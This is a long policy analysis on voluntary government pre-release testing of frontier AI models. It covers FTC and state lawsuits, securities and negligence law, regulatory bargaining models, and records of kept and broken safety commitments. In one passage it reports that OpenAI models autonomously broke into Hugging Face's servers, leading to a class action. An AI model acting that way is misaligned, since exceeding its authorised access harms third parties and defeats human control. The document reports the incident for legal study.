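| False registration statement under section 11 of the Securities Act | A material untrue or misleading statement in the document that registers shares for sale, at the time it took effect | Investors who can trace their shares to that document | Damages, with no need to prove that the company intended to mislead |

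Under the FTC's own test, which Reed Smith's *FTC proposes policy prohibiting deceptive steering of AI products and services* restates, the agency does not have to prove intent. Materiality would be harder to prove, because a promise to let the NSA examine a model is addressed to the government, and most people choosing a chatbot have never heard of it. The FTC's claim would be much stronger if the company told banks on its sales page that every model went through federal testing before release. To treat a broken promise about the future as deception, the FTC would also have to show that the company never meant to keep it or kept advertising it after abandoning it.

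In a warning about customer data, quoted in MediaPost's *FTC Warns AI Companies To Keep Privacy Promises*, the FTC said that companies must keep commitments to customers "regardless of how or where the commitment was made". It cited its cases against the health companies GoodRx and BetterHelp, which had allegedly promised confidentiality and then disclosed people's data for advertising. That reasoning could extend to safety promises. However, the FTC's earlier AI initiatives largely concerned claims about what AI products could do, according to Inside Privacy's *FTC Seeks Comment on Proposed Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy*.

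In July 2026 the FTC proposed a policy under which companies might commit deception by altering a model's outputs to satisfy state laws. The advocacy group EPIC objected in *Comments of the Electronic Privacy Information Center* (2026) that companies are more likely to deceive consumers by breaking those laws than by obeying them. The dispute suggests that the current FTC is more interested in how states influence models than in whether developers keep their safety pledges.

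### Florida's case against OpenAI

State attorneys general have been more active. On 1 June 2026, Florida's attorney general sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman. Florida's complaint (2026) alleges, among other things, that OpenAI falsely represented that ChatGPT "goes through adequate safety testing". Its main example is GPT-4o, released in 2024. The state alleges that OpenAI brought the launch forward to the day before a rival Google release and replaced months of testing with a one-week evaluation, although the company's own safety policy, the Preparedness Framework, required extensive evaluation of high-risk systems.

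The complaint also describes a promise that would be easier to measure. OpenAI pledged 20% of its computing power to a team working on how to keep advanced AI under control, and Florida alleges that the team got only 1–2%. Florida includes this as background but doesn't list it among the deceptive statements, perhaps because the pledge would have led few consumers to choose ChatGPT. Much of the evidence comes from press interviews with former staff, so Florida still has to prove these facts in court.

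In September, a federal judge sent Florida's suit against OpenAI back to state court without deciding whether OpenAI had deceived anyone (Dickerson, 2026, *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court*). Florida then asked for a temporary injunction to stop OpenAI from building new models without independent guardrails (Stan, 2026, *“Stop calling it safe”*). A judge may well refuse, but the request shows that a state can use an ordinary consumer protection law to ask for much more than a corrected advertisement.

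Developers write their own safety frameworks, and vague wording can give them a defence even where a statute makes those frameworks binding. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, without safeguards that the company's framework required for models with high cyber risk. California law binds large developers to their frameworks and forbids misleading statements about compliance. OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework but conceded that its wording was "ambiguous", according to Fortune's *OpenAI violated California's AI safety law* (2026).

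A promise is easier to check when it has deadlines. When six developers signed the White House's joint commitment in September, Trump called it "morally binding", and Duball found no enforcement mechanism. In December the companies agreed to a timetable, described in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026). By 31 December 2026 each company is to form an internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a roadmap for technical controls. By 31 January 2027 each is to have minimum internal standards in place and "aim to" hold a meeting of an independent board committee.

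Anyone can check on 1 January whether a company has announced a roadmap. But the board meeting is only an aim, and the auditors have no deadline. The pledges remain voluntary and do not cover government access to models. Andrew Ferguson, a vice chair of the White House AI task force, was among the officials at the meeting, and he chaired the FTC when it issued its July proposal. The FTC would know exactly what the companies had promised, but it might be reluctant to sue over a White House agreement.

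### Promises to investors

Investors may also be able to sue under securities law over a broken safety promise. Anthropic became a listed company in November 2026, joining Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia. Rule 10b-5, the federal rule against securities fraud, also covers sales of private shares, so OpenAI's investors could use it too, but a listed company has many more potential claimants and a daily share price from which to measure losses.

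Investors rarely have a claim based on silence alone. The Supreme Court held in *Macquarie v. Moab* (2024) that a pure omission does not violate Rule 10b-5(b), which covers misleading statements, but a half-truth, which misleads by leaving something out, does. A developer could therefore decline government testing without telling investors, unless another rule required disclosure. It would risk liability if it told them that it gave the government early access to its most capable models while withholding one of them.

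Such a statement could well be material. Export controls led Anthropic to suspend two models in June 2026, so a reasonable investor might want to know whether a company was cooperating with the officials who could impose such controls again. Courts usually dismiss claims based on general statements, such as a commitment to safety, because they do not expect investors to rely on such statements. They are more receptive to claims based on descriptions of particular procedures or results.

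Anthropic's share offering adds legal risk. Companies normally have some legal protection for forecasts and plans that turn out wrong, but Congress excluded statements made in connection with an initial public offering. Section 11 could also apply if the registration statement misdescribed Anthropic's testing practices at the time. The document would not become false if Anthropic was keeping a promise then but broke it a year later.

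The prospectus warned investors that the company might face "significant and unpredictable legal claims", according to a Reuters report cited by Duball. Such warnings help a company if the risk later materialises, but much less if it had already materialised when the company described it as a possibility. Neither Florida nor the other plaintiffs described here are suing as shareholders, so this use of securities law is still largely a prediction.

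### What the government owes a developer

Developers that hand over a model also need assurance, but they cannot enforce the order's protections in court. Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) advises developers to examine the detailed terms before opting in. The firm adds that foreign companies may face trouble in their home countries if they submit models to an American intelligence agency.

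Some protection exists without a contract. The Trade Secrets Act makes it a crime for federal employees to disclose trade secrets without legal authority. The Supreme Court held in *Chrysler Corp. v. Brown* (1979) that the Act does not let the owner sue, but a company can ask a court to review an agency's decision to release its information. The Freedom of Information Act exempts confidential commercial information from mandatory disclosure. If the parties use a CRADA, the statute governing CRADAs also forbids the agency to disclose the partner's trade secrets and lets the agency protect some of the joint results for up to five years.

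A written assurance matters most if the government discloses a secret deliberately. *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984) concerned pesticide data that Monsanto had submitted to the Environmental Protection Agency. The Supreme Court held that disclosing the data could be a taking of property, for which the Constitution requires compensation, if the law had guaranteed confidentiality when Monsanto submitted it. Without that guarantee, Monsanto had no reasonable basis to expect secrecy. A developer is therefore better off getting a specific promise of confidentiality before it gives the government access.

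None of this fully addresses the theft of model weights. A leak by a rogue government employee would probably not count as a taking, because the government would not have authorised it. The developer might sue the government for negligence under the Federal Tort Claims Act, but that statute excludes many decisions that involve official discretion. Even a successful claim would bring only money, and competitors or hostile governments might still have the weights.

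### How a voluntary standard could become binding

Negligence law could make the scheme matter to companies that never joined it. A claimant must generally show that the developer owed a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care, and thereby caused harm. If most frontier developers let the government test their models, a claimant could argue that a reasonable company would have done the same. The law firm Ropes & Gray predicts that voluntary frameworks with broad participation will tend to "harden into de facto standards of care". Taft, another law firm, says in its client note *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models* that participation may become an industry norm.

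Common practice is evidence of reasonable care, but it is not conclusive. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), a federal appeals court held a tug owner liable for barges lost in a storm because the tugs had no working radios to receive weather warnings. Few tug companies supplied radios then, but Judge Learned Hand wrote that a whole industry could lag behind what was reasonable. Likewise, passing or declining a government review would not settle whether a developer had been careful, and a jury could find either way.

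The access scheme would be an awkward standard in court. Its benchmark is classified and its framework is secret, so a claimant could hardly show what a reviewer would have required. The claimant would also have to prove that a review would have caught the flaw in time. Another obstacle is whether the developer owed a duty at all. In a lawsuit over the 2025 shooting at Florida State University, OpenAI argues that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*.

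People who suffer harm may be able to sue without relying on the scheme. After OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's servers in July, claimants brought a class action in San Francisco under a California law on unauthorised computer access. Duball reports that they argue the models' autonomy is no defence. Their case does not depend on whether OpenAI had offered those models to the government.

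Insurers could also put pressure on developers by asking whether they submit models for review, then charging more or refusing cover if they don't. A developer that answered falsely could lose its cover. This is plausible because insurers already ask similar questions about cybersecurity, but no insurer is publicly known to have made participation in the access scheme a condition of cover.

Customers could act more directly. A bank could refuse to buy a model unless the developer guaranteed in the contract that federal testers had examined it. If the guarantee was false, the bank could sue without proving that the public pledge behind it was legally binding. The closest existing example Ropes & Gray offers is California's certification framework, which is separate from the federal scheme and covers only companies that sell AI to the state. The firm thinks the framework may influence what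 other buyers expect.

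## Why governments choose invitations, and when firms accept them

A developer can turn down an invitation without legal penalty, so a government that relies on one gives up a good deal of control. Governments still choose invitations, partly because they are quick and partly because nothing stronger may be available. Developers often accept because they expect refusal to lead to something worse, such as a law. A simple model of this bargain from pollution economics gives a rough idea of how much access a government can expect.

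### The case for asking

The most obvious advantage of invitations is speed. Anthropic announced Mythos in April 2026, and by 1 August federal officials had finished a framework for reviewing models like it. Biden's permanent reporting rule was still a proposal when Trump revoked the order behind it after almost 15 months. Binding action can also be fast, however. The Commerce Department's BIS sent out its mandatory survey within three months because a statute already gave it the power to do so.

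Officials also depend on developers for information. Much of what the public knows about Mythos comes from Anthropic, which says the model has found thousands of high-severity software flaws (SiliconANGLE, *Trump delays AI executive order after tech industry pushback*, 2026). Lawmakers have to define dangerous abilities in advance, which is hard for a model nobody has built yet. In a voluntary scheme, officials can examine the actual model and question its engineers. But they need the company's goodwill to do this, which gives the company some say over the terms.

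A government can also keep an invitation secret. An agency normally has to publish a draft rule, but the White House could share its framework only with the companies it briefed.

Governments sometimes ask firms for voluntary access because they cannot get a law passed. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (September 2026) found lawmakers without a consensus and Trump still opposed to regulation. Lyon's *Self-Regulation, Taxation and Public Voluntary Environmental Agreements* (2000) noted that earlier work had treated voluntary environmental programmes as a cheaper and better substitute for regulation. In its more general model, such programmes may instead be weak tools that governments use when political opposition rules out a tax. A government's choice of a voluntary scheme is therefore poor evidence that the scheme works better than a law would.

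Finally, officials worry about slowing domestic industry. A company can leave a voluntary scheme when the delay becomes too expensive, so the scheme can hardly slow the industry more than companies will tolerate. This reassures those who fear losing a race with China, but it also means the government is likely to get the least access when competition is fiercest and companies are most tempted to rush.

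### Tim Wu's defence of threats

Officials who make a request often have some power over the company they are asking. American lawyers use "jawboning" to mean informal pressure by officials, through requests or threats rather than legal orders. Most legal scholars who write about it disapprove, but Tim Wu's *Agency Threats* (2011) defended it in some circumstances. Wu, a law professor at Columbia University, was about to become an adviser to the Federal Trade Commission at the time.

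A threat, in Wu's sense, can be a warning letter, an official speech, an interpretation of the law or a private meeting, but it must give at least some warning that the agency might act. Reports and general guidelines do not count. One of his examples is a 2004 speech in which Michael Powell, then chairman of the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), told internet providers to respect four "Internet Freedoms" of their customers, including the freedom to use the applications of their choice. The FCC had made no rule requiring this.

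The argument concerns an agency facing a new technology it does not yet understand. If the agency makes a binding rule, it may lock a mistake into law for years, and lawsuits over the rule will leave everyone uncertain in the meantime. If it does nothing, companies will settle the industry's habits and business models without any public input. A threat lets the agency influence companies while it is still learning, and officials can usually withdraw it if it proves unnecessary. Wu added that companies may also prefer threats to the "legal paralysis" of formal procedure.

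He limited the defence to rapidly changing industries, where the facts are "highly unclear and evolving", and thought informal methods much harder to justify in a mature industry. He also listed uses of threats that he considered presumptively abusive, such as getting around an explicit limit that Congress has placed on an agency's power.

Frontier AI meets Wu's main condition about as well as any industry could. But Executive Order 14409 is not a threat in his sense, because it does not state what officials will do if companies refuse. Any threat has to come from powers outside the order, such as export controls, and developers have to guess whether officials would use them in response to a refusal. Powell at least made clear in his speech what he wanted the whole industry to do. Wu's defence is weaker for pressure that companies can only infer.

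### The critics' objections

Wu quotes an earlier critic, the law professor Lars Noah, who called agency threats an "intractable problem" because officials' discretion is so wide and hard to control. *"Agency Threats" and the Rule of Law* (Brito, 2014) is the most direct reply to Wu. Jerry Brito, then at the Mercatus Center, argued that Wu had offered a false choice between making a rule and doing nothing. An agency that lacks facts can open an inquiry, hold workshops, or begin making a rule and stop if it proves unnecessary. The Administrative Procedure Act also allows emergency rules.

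That objection works less well for pre-release access to AI models than it does against an agency that already has legal power over an industry and merely finds the procedure slow. An emergency rule still needs a statute, and no agency had clear power to make developers hand over models when Trump signed his order. Investigating is a more useful option than an emergency rule, as BIS showed with its survey.

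Brito's point about the harm threats can do is harder to answer. Wu stressed that a company can ignore a threat because it isn't binding. Brito replied that agencies make threats because companies don't ignore them, so a mistaken threat does damage. He thought mistakes were more likely in a fast-moving industry, where officials know least. He also doubted that officials would readily withdraw a threat, because they would want to protect their reputations.

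Brito's examples show how little chance a company may have to defend itself. In 2010 the Federal Trade Commission warned 78 retailers about clothes sold as bamboo that it suspected were rayon. Brito found no sign in the letter that the agency had evidence against the retailers. Warning letters from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can be worse, because the FDA has sometimes advised government buyers not to deal with a drug company until the company resolves the complaint. The federal government is the country's largest buyer of prescription drugs. When companies have gone to court, the FDA has argued that it has not yet made a final decision for a judge to review.

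Powell's speech led to a similar case. The FCC opened an investigation into Madison River, a small telephone company that was allegedly blocking internet calls. In less than a month the company agreed to stop and made a "voluntary" payment of $15,000, without admitting any wrongdoing. Five years later, in a case brought by the larger company Comcast, a federal appeals court held that the FCC had lacked authority to enforce a policy based on Powell's principles. A company under informal pressure, particularly a small one that wants the matter to end, may thus give in to a demand that would have failed in court.

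Brito's longest example is Buckyballs, sets of small magnetic balls that two friends began selling as a desk toy in 2009. Children swallowed the magnets and suffered blocked intestines. After the Consumer Product Safety Commission contacted the company in March 2010, the company removed its "13+" labels, added a warning to keep the product away from all children and cooperated in a voluntary recall. Brito argues that further threats from the commission then drove it out of business. He presents this as one anecdote, and a defender of informal pressure could say that the commission was right to act fast because the danger to children was real. Still, the company's early cooperation did not protect it, and an AI developer might well conclude that cooperating would not protect it either.

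Informal methods also leave more room for favouritism. Wu's defence relies on faith that agencies will represent the public's interest, and Brito thinks the evidence is against this. Rulemaking at least forces an agency to state a standard and apply it to every company it covers. Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute made a related criticism of the June 2026 order, which lets officials help choose who gets early access to a model. Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models* quotes his warning about "potential weaponization against companies that have any sort of conflict with the administration".

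### The order that Trump declined to sign

An earlier version of the June order is a good test of these arguments. Trump was due to sign it in front of technology executives on 21 May 2026. The White House called off the ceremony about three hours before it was due to start, when some of the guests were already on their way to Washington. Trump told reporters that he "didn't like certain aspects" of the order and did not want to do anything that would get in the way of America's lead over China.

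Reports differ on whether the 90-day review in this draft would have been mandatory. Quartz (2026) wrote that the order would have required companies to give officials previews of their models. The Next Web's *Trump quietly signs a downsized AI executive order* described a "90-day mandatory" review with formal evaluation powers and reporting requirements for developers. WIRED's *This Is How Trump Finally Signed the AI Executive Order* also used the word "required".

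The best evidence, however, indicates that the earlier draft was also voluntary. Gizmodo's *Here’s the Executive Order on AI That Gave Trump Cold Feet* printed a leaked copy in full. Section 3 directs agencies to design "a voluntary framework" through which developers "would be able to" give the government access for "up to 90 days". The draft already contains the clause against mandatory licensing, in almost the same words as the signed order. It does not contain the reporting requirements that The Next Web mentions. SiliconANGLE, summarising Politico, and Fortune (2026), writing the day after the cancelled ceremony, also described participation as voluntary.

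Some of the confusion may come from earlier drafts. Tom's Hardware mentions an "early, unsigned draft" that would have made review mandatory, which could be a different document from the one Trump turned down. Gizmodo's copy is dated "May XX", so somebody may have edited it after it leaked. Most likely, officials considered a mandatory review at some stage but offered Trump a voluntary one.

### Who objected, and what changed by 2 June

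The main accounts agree on only one opponent of the draft: David Sacks, a venture capitalist and Trump's former AI adviser. According to Gizmodo, he told Trump that companies were already cooperating, that federal review could slow them down and help China, and that a voluntary scheme might one day become mandatory. The draft's licensing clause was meant to address this last fear, but evidently failed to.

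Accounts of the other calls conflict. Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* (2026) reports that Sacks, Elon Musk of xAI and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta all spoke to Trump between Wednesday night and Thursday morning. The Washington Post reported that calls from the three men had persuaded him not to sign. Musk denied this and said he had spoken to Trump only after the president declined to sign, and Meta said much the same about Zuckerberg, according to The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper. SiliconANGLE reports that OpenAI supported the order, so the industry was not united.

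One industry source raised more practical objections, asking Axios why the Treasury would have a leading role in fixing software flaws when other agencies usually do that work. The source also asked whether giving a model to the American government for 90 days would stop a company from sharing it with allied countries that wanted to run their own tests. The ceremony may also have mattered, because the heads of Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI had all said they could not attend.

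On the other side, Steve Bannon, a former White House strategist, and more than 60 other conservatives had just urged Trump to require testing of advanced models. Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, set about rescuing the order, with help from Scott Bessent, the Treasury Secretary, and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director. WIRED reports that executives at several of the largest AI companies told the administration it could not delay forever, because their models kept getting more powerful. Officials worked through the weekend and met on Monday 1 June, with Sacks joining by phone. Trump approved the order that night, once he felt that enough of the industry supported a 30-day window, and signed it the next day.

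The shorter window was the main change. WIRED's sources said that little else of substance changed, although Fortune (2026) reported on the day of signing that it was unclear how far the text differed from the May version. In both versions, the scheme is voluntary, the NSA's director decides which models it covers, and the window is counted back from a model's release to trusted partners. The technology companies had reportedly asked for 14 days, so the final window fell between their figure and the government's, but much closer to theirs.

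The number of days caused so much trouble even though both texts set only a maximum, and a company could have offered 14 days under either. A maximum in a presidential order easily becomes what officials expect, so a company that offered 14 days out of a possible 90 might have looked uncooperative. The number also affected the government's workload. Frazier and Rozenshtein (2026), in *AI Governance by Phone Call*, cite Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a technology policy group, as saying that companies had recently released six models in three months. At that rate, if every model qualified and every review ran to the limit, officials would have about six reviews in progress at any time with a 90-day window and about two with a 30-day window.

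### What the episode says about the reasons

According to Trump, the decisive reason for the cancellation was fear of slowing American industry. The need for companies' cooperation also affected the result, because the White House showed them the draft before the signing and then waited for enough support. If the government had needed only legal authority, it could have consulted the same companies and overruled them.

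Officials revived the order in less than two weeks, which no rulemaking could match, but opponents had stopped it within two days of the White House sharing the draft with companies. Wu counts easy retraction as an advantage because officials can correct a mistake. In this case, the president had heard from different people between Wednesday and Thursday, but officials had learned nothing new about the technology that would explain the change.

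The lack of public notice made this easier. When an agency proposes a rule, it has to respond publicly to the important comments. The terms of the May draft became known through a leak, and only people who could reach the president or his aides could object in time. This is a kind of favouritism, even if unintended, because a small developer or a hospital had no comparable opportunity.

Frazier and Rozenshtein argue that opponents of the order were defeating their own purpose. Without an order, the government would still get access to models, but through private arrangements on terms that officials set case by case. They quote the former White House AI adviser Dean Ball, who called this alternative "opaque and essentially lawless". They also expect a government without a settled process to overreact when a serious AI-enabled cyberattack comes. Frazier is not neutral, because he and Ball had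 proposed a similar testing period. The argument is sound for a published scheme, but the White House later kept the details of its scheme secret.

### A model of the bargain

The threat of legislation can give companies a reason to accept an invitation they would otherwise decline. Segerson and Miceli (1998), in *Voluntary Environmental Agreements*, model this for pollution. A regulator negotiates with one firm, or with a representative of a whole industry, over how much pollution to cut. If they fail to agree, the legislature may pass a law that forces a cut, but neither side knows whether it will.

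Let p be the probability of a law and C_s the cost of that law to the firm. A firm that refuses to make a deal then has an expected cost of p times C_s. If C_v is the cost of the voluntary deal, the firm accepts when

C_v ≤ p × C_s.

The regulator makes the same kind of comparison, but looks at the public's gain instead of the firm's costs. Let N_v be the net benefit of the voluntary deal to society, meaning its benefits minus everyone's costs, and N_s the net benefit of the law. The regulator accepts when

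N_v ≥ p × N_s.

A deal that satisfies both conditions often exists, partly because a firm that acts voluntarily can usually choose the cheapest method. *Voluntary Approaches to Environmental Protection* (Segerson and Miceli, 1997) identifies this flexibility as the main advantage of such agreements. Firms also benefit from certainty. Cutting pollution by ten tonnes normally costs less than half as much as cutting it by twenty, because firms make the easy cuts first. A firm facing an even chance of a twenty-tonne law would therefore prefer a certain cut of ten tonnes, and the average reduction in pollution would be the same.

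The firm's condition sets the largest burden it will accept, and the regulator's condition sets the smallest one worth having. Where they settle between these limits depends on their bargaining power. If p falls, both limits fall. The regulator will accept less because refusing a poor deal would then probably leave it with neither a law nor a deal. A weak threat therefore produces a weak agreement, which a sensible regulator may still sign. Segerson and Miceli concluded that voluntary agreements can leave the environment better or worse off than legislation would, depending on bargaining power, the strength of the threat and, where the regulator offers subsidies, the cost of raising public money.

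### An invented example

The same reasoning applies to model access if the two sides negotiate over days of government access instead of tonnes. Every figure in this example is invented. Suppose a statute would cost a developer $60 million and each day of access costs it $1 million, mainly by delaying its launch.

If the developer thinks the statute has a 25% chance of passing, the statute's expected cost is 0.25 × $60 million = $15 million, and the developer will accept up to 15 days of access. If the chance is only 5%, the expected cost is $3 million and the developer will accept up to three days. At $1 million a day, the 90 days in the May draft would cost $90 million, which is more than the $60 million cost of the statute, so the developer would refuse even if it were certain that the statute would pass.

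Suppose the statute would bring society a net benefit of $80 million and each day of voluntary access brings $2 million. If the statute has a 25% chance of passing, the government should accept a voluntary agreement only if it provides at least ten days of access, worth $20 million. If the chance is 5%, the government should accept as few as two days.

Suppose that officials can also impose a sanction that would cost the developer $1 billion. The developer puts the chance of this at 2% if it refuses access and 1.5% if it takes part, which gives expected losses of $20 million and $15 million. Only the difference matters to its decision, so the possible sanction adds $5 million, or five days, to the cost it will accept to take part.

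| Chance of a statute | Fewest days the government should accept | Most days the developer will accept | Most days with the sanction added |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 10 | 15 | 20 |
| 5% | 2 | 3 | 8 |

A billion-dollar sanction adds only five days here because taking part does little to protect the developer from it. If taking part removed the risk entirely, the difference in expected loss would be $20 million and the developer would accept 20 extra days. If the risk were the same either way, a sanction of any size would add no days. Taking part could even raise the risk, since officials who test a model learn what it can do. A developer that put its chance of sanction at 2.5% after taking part and 2% after refusing would offer five days fewer than with no sanction.

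A government that wants more access should therefore make cooperation visibly safer for firms, which may be easier than making the sanction for refusing harsher. American officials have probably not managed this. The export controls of June 2026 hit Anthropic, which had let the government test its models under an agreement for almost two years.

### What the model leaves out

In the model, an agreement removes the threat of a law. An American agency can't promise that, because Congress, California or New York could still pass one regardless of what the White House has agreed with a company. If taking part only lowers the chance of a statute from 25% to 15%, the developer in the example saves an expected $6 million and will accept six days instead of 15. Executive officials can therefore get less from developers than a regulator who can speak for the legislature.

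The two sides may also disagree about how likely the threatened statute is to pass. If the government puts the chance at 25% and holds out for ten days, while the developer puts it at 5% and offers at most three, they will not reach an agreement. This could easily happen in Washington, where a bill's prospects can change within weeks.

A statute might do the developer little harm, or even benefit it. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a September draft that would have placed a duty of care on AI companies and let the government block unsafe models, but would also have overridden state AI laws. A company that finds it expensive to comply with many different state laws might welcome the bill on balance. Its C_s would then be small or negative, and the prospect of the bill would give it no reason to offer access.

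The 1998 model has only one firm. When several companies face the same threat, each would like the others to do enough to keep Congress from legislating while it gives up nothing itself. Dawson and Segerson (2000), in *Voluntary Agreements with Industries*, studied an industry with a shared pollution target and the threat of a tax, and found that a group of firms still has reason to take part despite the free riders. Competition probably makes free riding a worse problem for AI. A polluter that cuts emissions mostly just bears a cost, but a developer that waits 30 days may lose customers to a rival that didn't wait, and may have trouble getting them back.

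Some companies join without being threatened because they get something in return. *Voluntary vs. Mandatory Approaches to Nonpoint Pollution Control* (Segerson, 1998) points out that programmes against farm runoff have long relied on sharing farmers' costs. AI developers get free work from skilled testers and perhaps a better chance of selling to the government. In the example, a developer would accept another four days in return for help worth $4 million. Reputation is another reason to join if customers trust a tested model more, but a developer could also lose business abroad if foreign customers dislike its closeness to American intelligence agencies.

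The burden of each day of government testing also varies. Testing may add almost no burden while the developer is still finishing its own checks, but it adds much more if it delays the launch. Developers therefore have a good reason to offer early access to an unfinished version, though officials would then learn less about the model that customers eventually get.

The model also doesn't cover whether a deal that satisfies both parties is good for everyone else. Hansen (1997), in *Environmental Regulation through Voluntary Agreements*, modelled how governments make and carry out such policies and urged caution, because he could not rule out agreements that raise firms' costs and leave society worse off. For AI, the parties left out would include smaller developers and the public, who are not present when officials and large companies settle the terms at the White House.

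Perhaps the largest omission is that companies can change p themselves. Glachant's *Voluntary Agreements under Endogenous Legislative Threats* (2003) models the strength and probability of the threatened law as the outcome of a political contest instead of fixing them in advance. A company can then lobby against the law and, if that works, offer less in the voluntary deal.

Events in September 2026 fit this picture fairly well. On 10 September, *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported that senators from both parties might introduce an AI safety bill within a week. By 29 September the talks had stalled, and it was unclear whether there would be a bipartisan bill before the election, according to *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026). Two days later, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*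 (Belmore, 2026) reported that a Republican's objection had blocked a separate bill from Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat.

AI companies agreed to the White House's voluntary safety pledge the same day that news of the stalled talks appeared. *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (Stan, 2026) traces the idea to a conversation between Zuckerberg and House Speaker Mike Johnson at a state dinner the week before. Zuckerberg then circulated a draft among the executives. The one-page pledge had no timetable. Amazon did not sign it, although its founder, Jeff Bezos, was at the White House lunch where executives agreed to it.

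The weak pledge fits the model, because the threat of legislation was fading, but the timing doesn't prove that the fading threat made the pledge weak. Zuckerberg had the idea before the collapse of the Senate talks became public, and he may have been trying to head off a bill he still thought possible. The signatories also accepted some deadlines in December. They may have thought by then that Congress was more likely to act, or cared more about their standing with Trump than about any bill.

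## How well voluntary commitments have been kept

AI developers have been making safety promises to governments since 2023, long enough to check how well they have kept them. The leading companies have documented more of what they promised than the rest, but promises to let governments test models before release have been among the least reliably kept. Two older voluntary schemes, for car emissions and genetically engineered crops, help explain why some voluntary schemes work much better than others.

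### The White House commitments

The most detailed assessment covers the pledges that companies made to the Biden White House. Seven companies signed in July 2023, eight more in September 2023 and Apple in July 2024. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored all 16. It split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company tested its models with an internal red team. Two researchers separately scored every company on every indicator, using only what the company itself had published by 31 December 2024. They agreed on 75.6% of the 480 company-indicator pairs and settled the rest with their co-authors.

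Companies met 53.3% of the indicators on average. OpenAI did best, with 25 of the 30 (83.3%), ahead of Anthropic (80%), Google (76.7%) and Microsoft (73.3%). Apple came last with four (13.3%), although it had signed only five months before the cut-off. Scores also varied widely between commitments.

| Commitment | Average score | What lies behind the score |
|---|---|---|
| Watermarks and other marks of origin | 92% | Many companies got full marks because they made no audio or image models |
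| Public reporting | 64% | Every company described its model's capabilities, but fewer than half published safety evaluations |
| Research on societal risks | 55% | The wording was very broad |
| Information sharing | 53% | All 16 had joined a government-backed consortium |
| Red-teaming | 35% | Seven companies documented internal red-teaming |
| Help with society's greatest challenges | 35% | No company met the indicator on helping citizens understand AI |
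| Rewards for outsiders who report flaws | 34% | Eight companies scored zero |
| Security of model weights | 17% or 23% | At least ten companies scored zero |

The study contains two different averages for weight security only because Palantir, a data analytics company, gets zero in the text and full marks in the detailed results. This discrepancy has little effect on the overall average.

Only OpenAI and Anthropic earned the point for sharing information with the government, both through their testing agreements with the US AI Safety Institute. Fourteen other companies had signed the pledge on information sharing without showing publicly that they gave the government anything beyond what they told everyone else. The pledge was therefore a poor way of getting access to models.

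A zero in this study means that the researchers found too little public evidence that a company had kept a commitment. It does not show that the company broke it. Only the commitment on public reporting required companies to publish anything. Some had good reasons for silence, since describing in detail how they guard their model weights could help a thief. But each indicator on weight security was met by at least one company, so companies could safely disclose something.

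The scoring could also be too generous. Meta got a point for protecting children because it worked with two child safety organisations, even though encryption on its platforms makes abuse harder to detect. Similarly, Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House* reports that Google, Microsoft and Meta technically kept their pledge to reward outsiders for finding flaws, but their reward programmes excluded jailbreaks, the tricks that get a model to ignore its safeguards.

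### The Seoul commitments

Sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, and the number later rose to 20. The signatories promised to assess severe risks, set thresholds beyond which a risk would be intolerable, and not develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds. They also promised to publish a safety framework explaining how they would do this.

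The simplest promise, to publish a framework, is also easy to check. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) reports that eight of the 20 signatories had not published one, including all three Chinese companies (MiniMax, Zhipu and 01.AI). So 60% had kept this promise about a year and a half after the summit.

The quality of the published frameworks is harder to judge. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored all 12 against 65 weighted criteria, which draw on risk management in older industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The scores were low, though the researchers, who work at the nonprofit SaferAI, acknowledged that this might be natural in such a young field. They also found many commitments too vague for an outsider to predict what a company would do or to check later whether it had kept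 them.

Even a precise framework does not show whether staff follow it. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) recommends that companies hire outsiders to check, and notes that Anthropic and G42, a technology company in the United Arab Emirates, had already promised to do so. An outside reviewer could see internal records that researchers like Wang and Stelling could not. But the company would still choose and pay the reviewer, and could withhold an embarrassing report unless it had agreed to publish it.

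### What Britain thought it had agreed at Bletchley

Britain made pre-release access the centre of its AI policy earlier than any other country. In November 2023, at the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, Prime Minister Rishi Sunak announced that governments and AI companies would work together to test new models before release. Eight companies had agreed to deepen the access they already gave to a government taskforce, which was about to become the AI Safety Institute. (The government renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025.)

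Nobody published the agreement's terms. UKTN's *Companies agree to test safety of AI models before release, says Sunak* (2023) reported on the day of the announcement that it was unclear whether the agreement was voluntary or binding. According to the law firm Pinsent Masons, the institute would not declare any system safe or take responsibility for decisions to release one. Britain would therefore have had no veto over a release even if every company had cooperated fully.

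In February 2024 the government still sounded confident. A spokesperson told the Financial Times, in remarks also carried by China Daily (2024), that testing was under way and that access before deployment was one of the key agreements companies had made at the summit. The spokesperson said the government would expect companies to act before launch on any risks the institute found.

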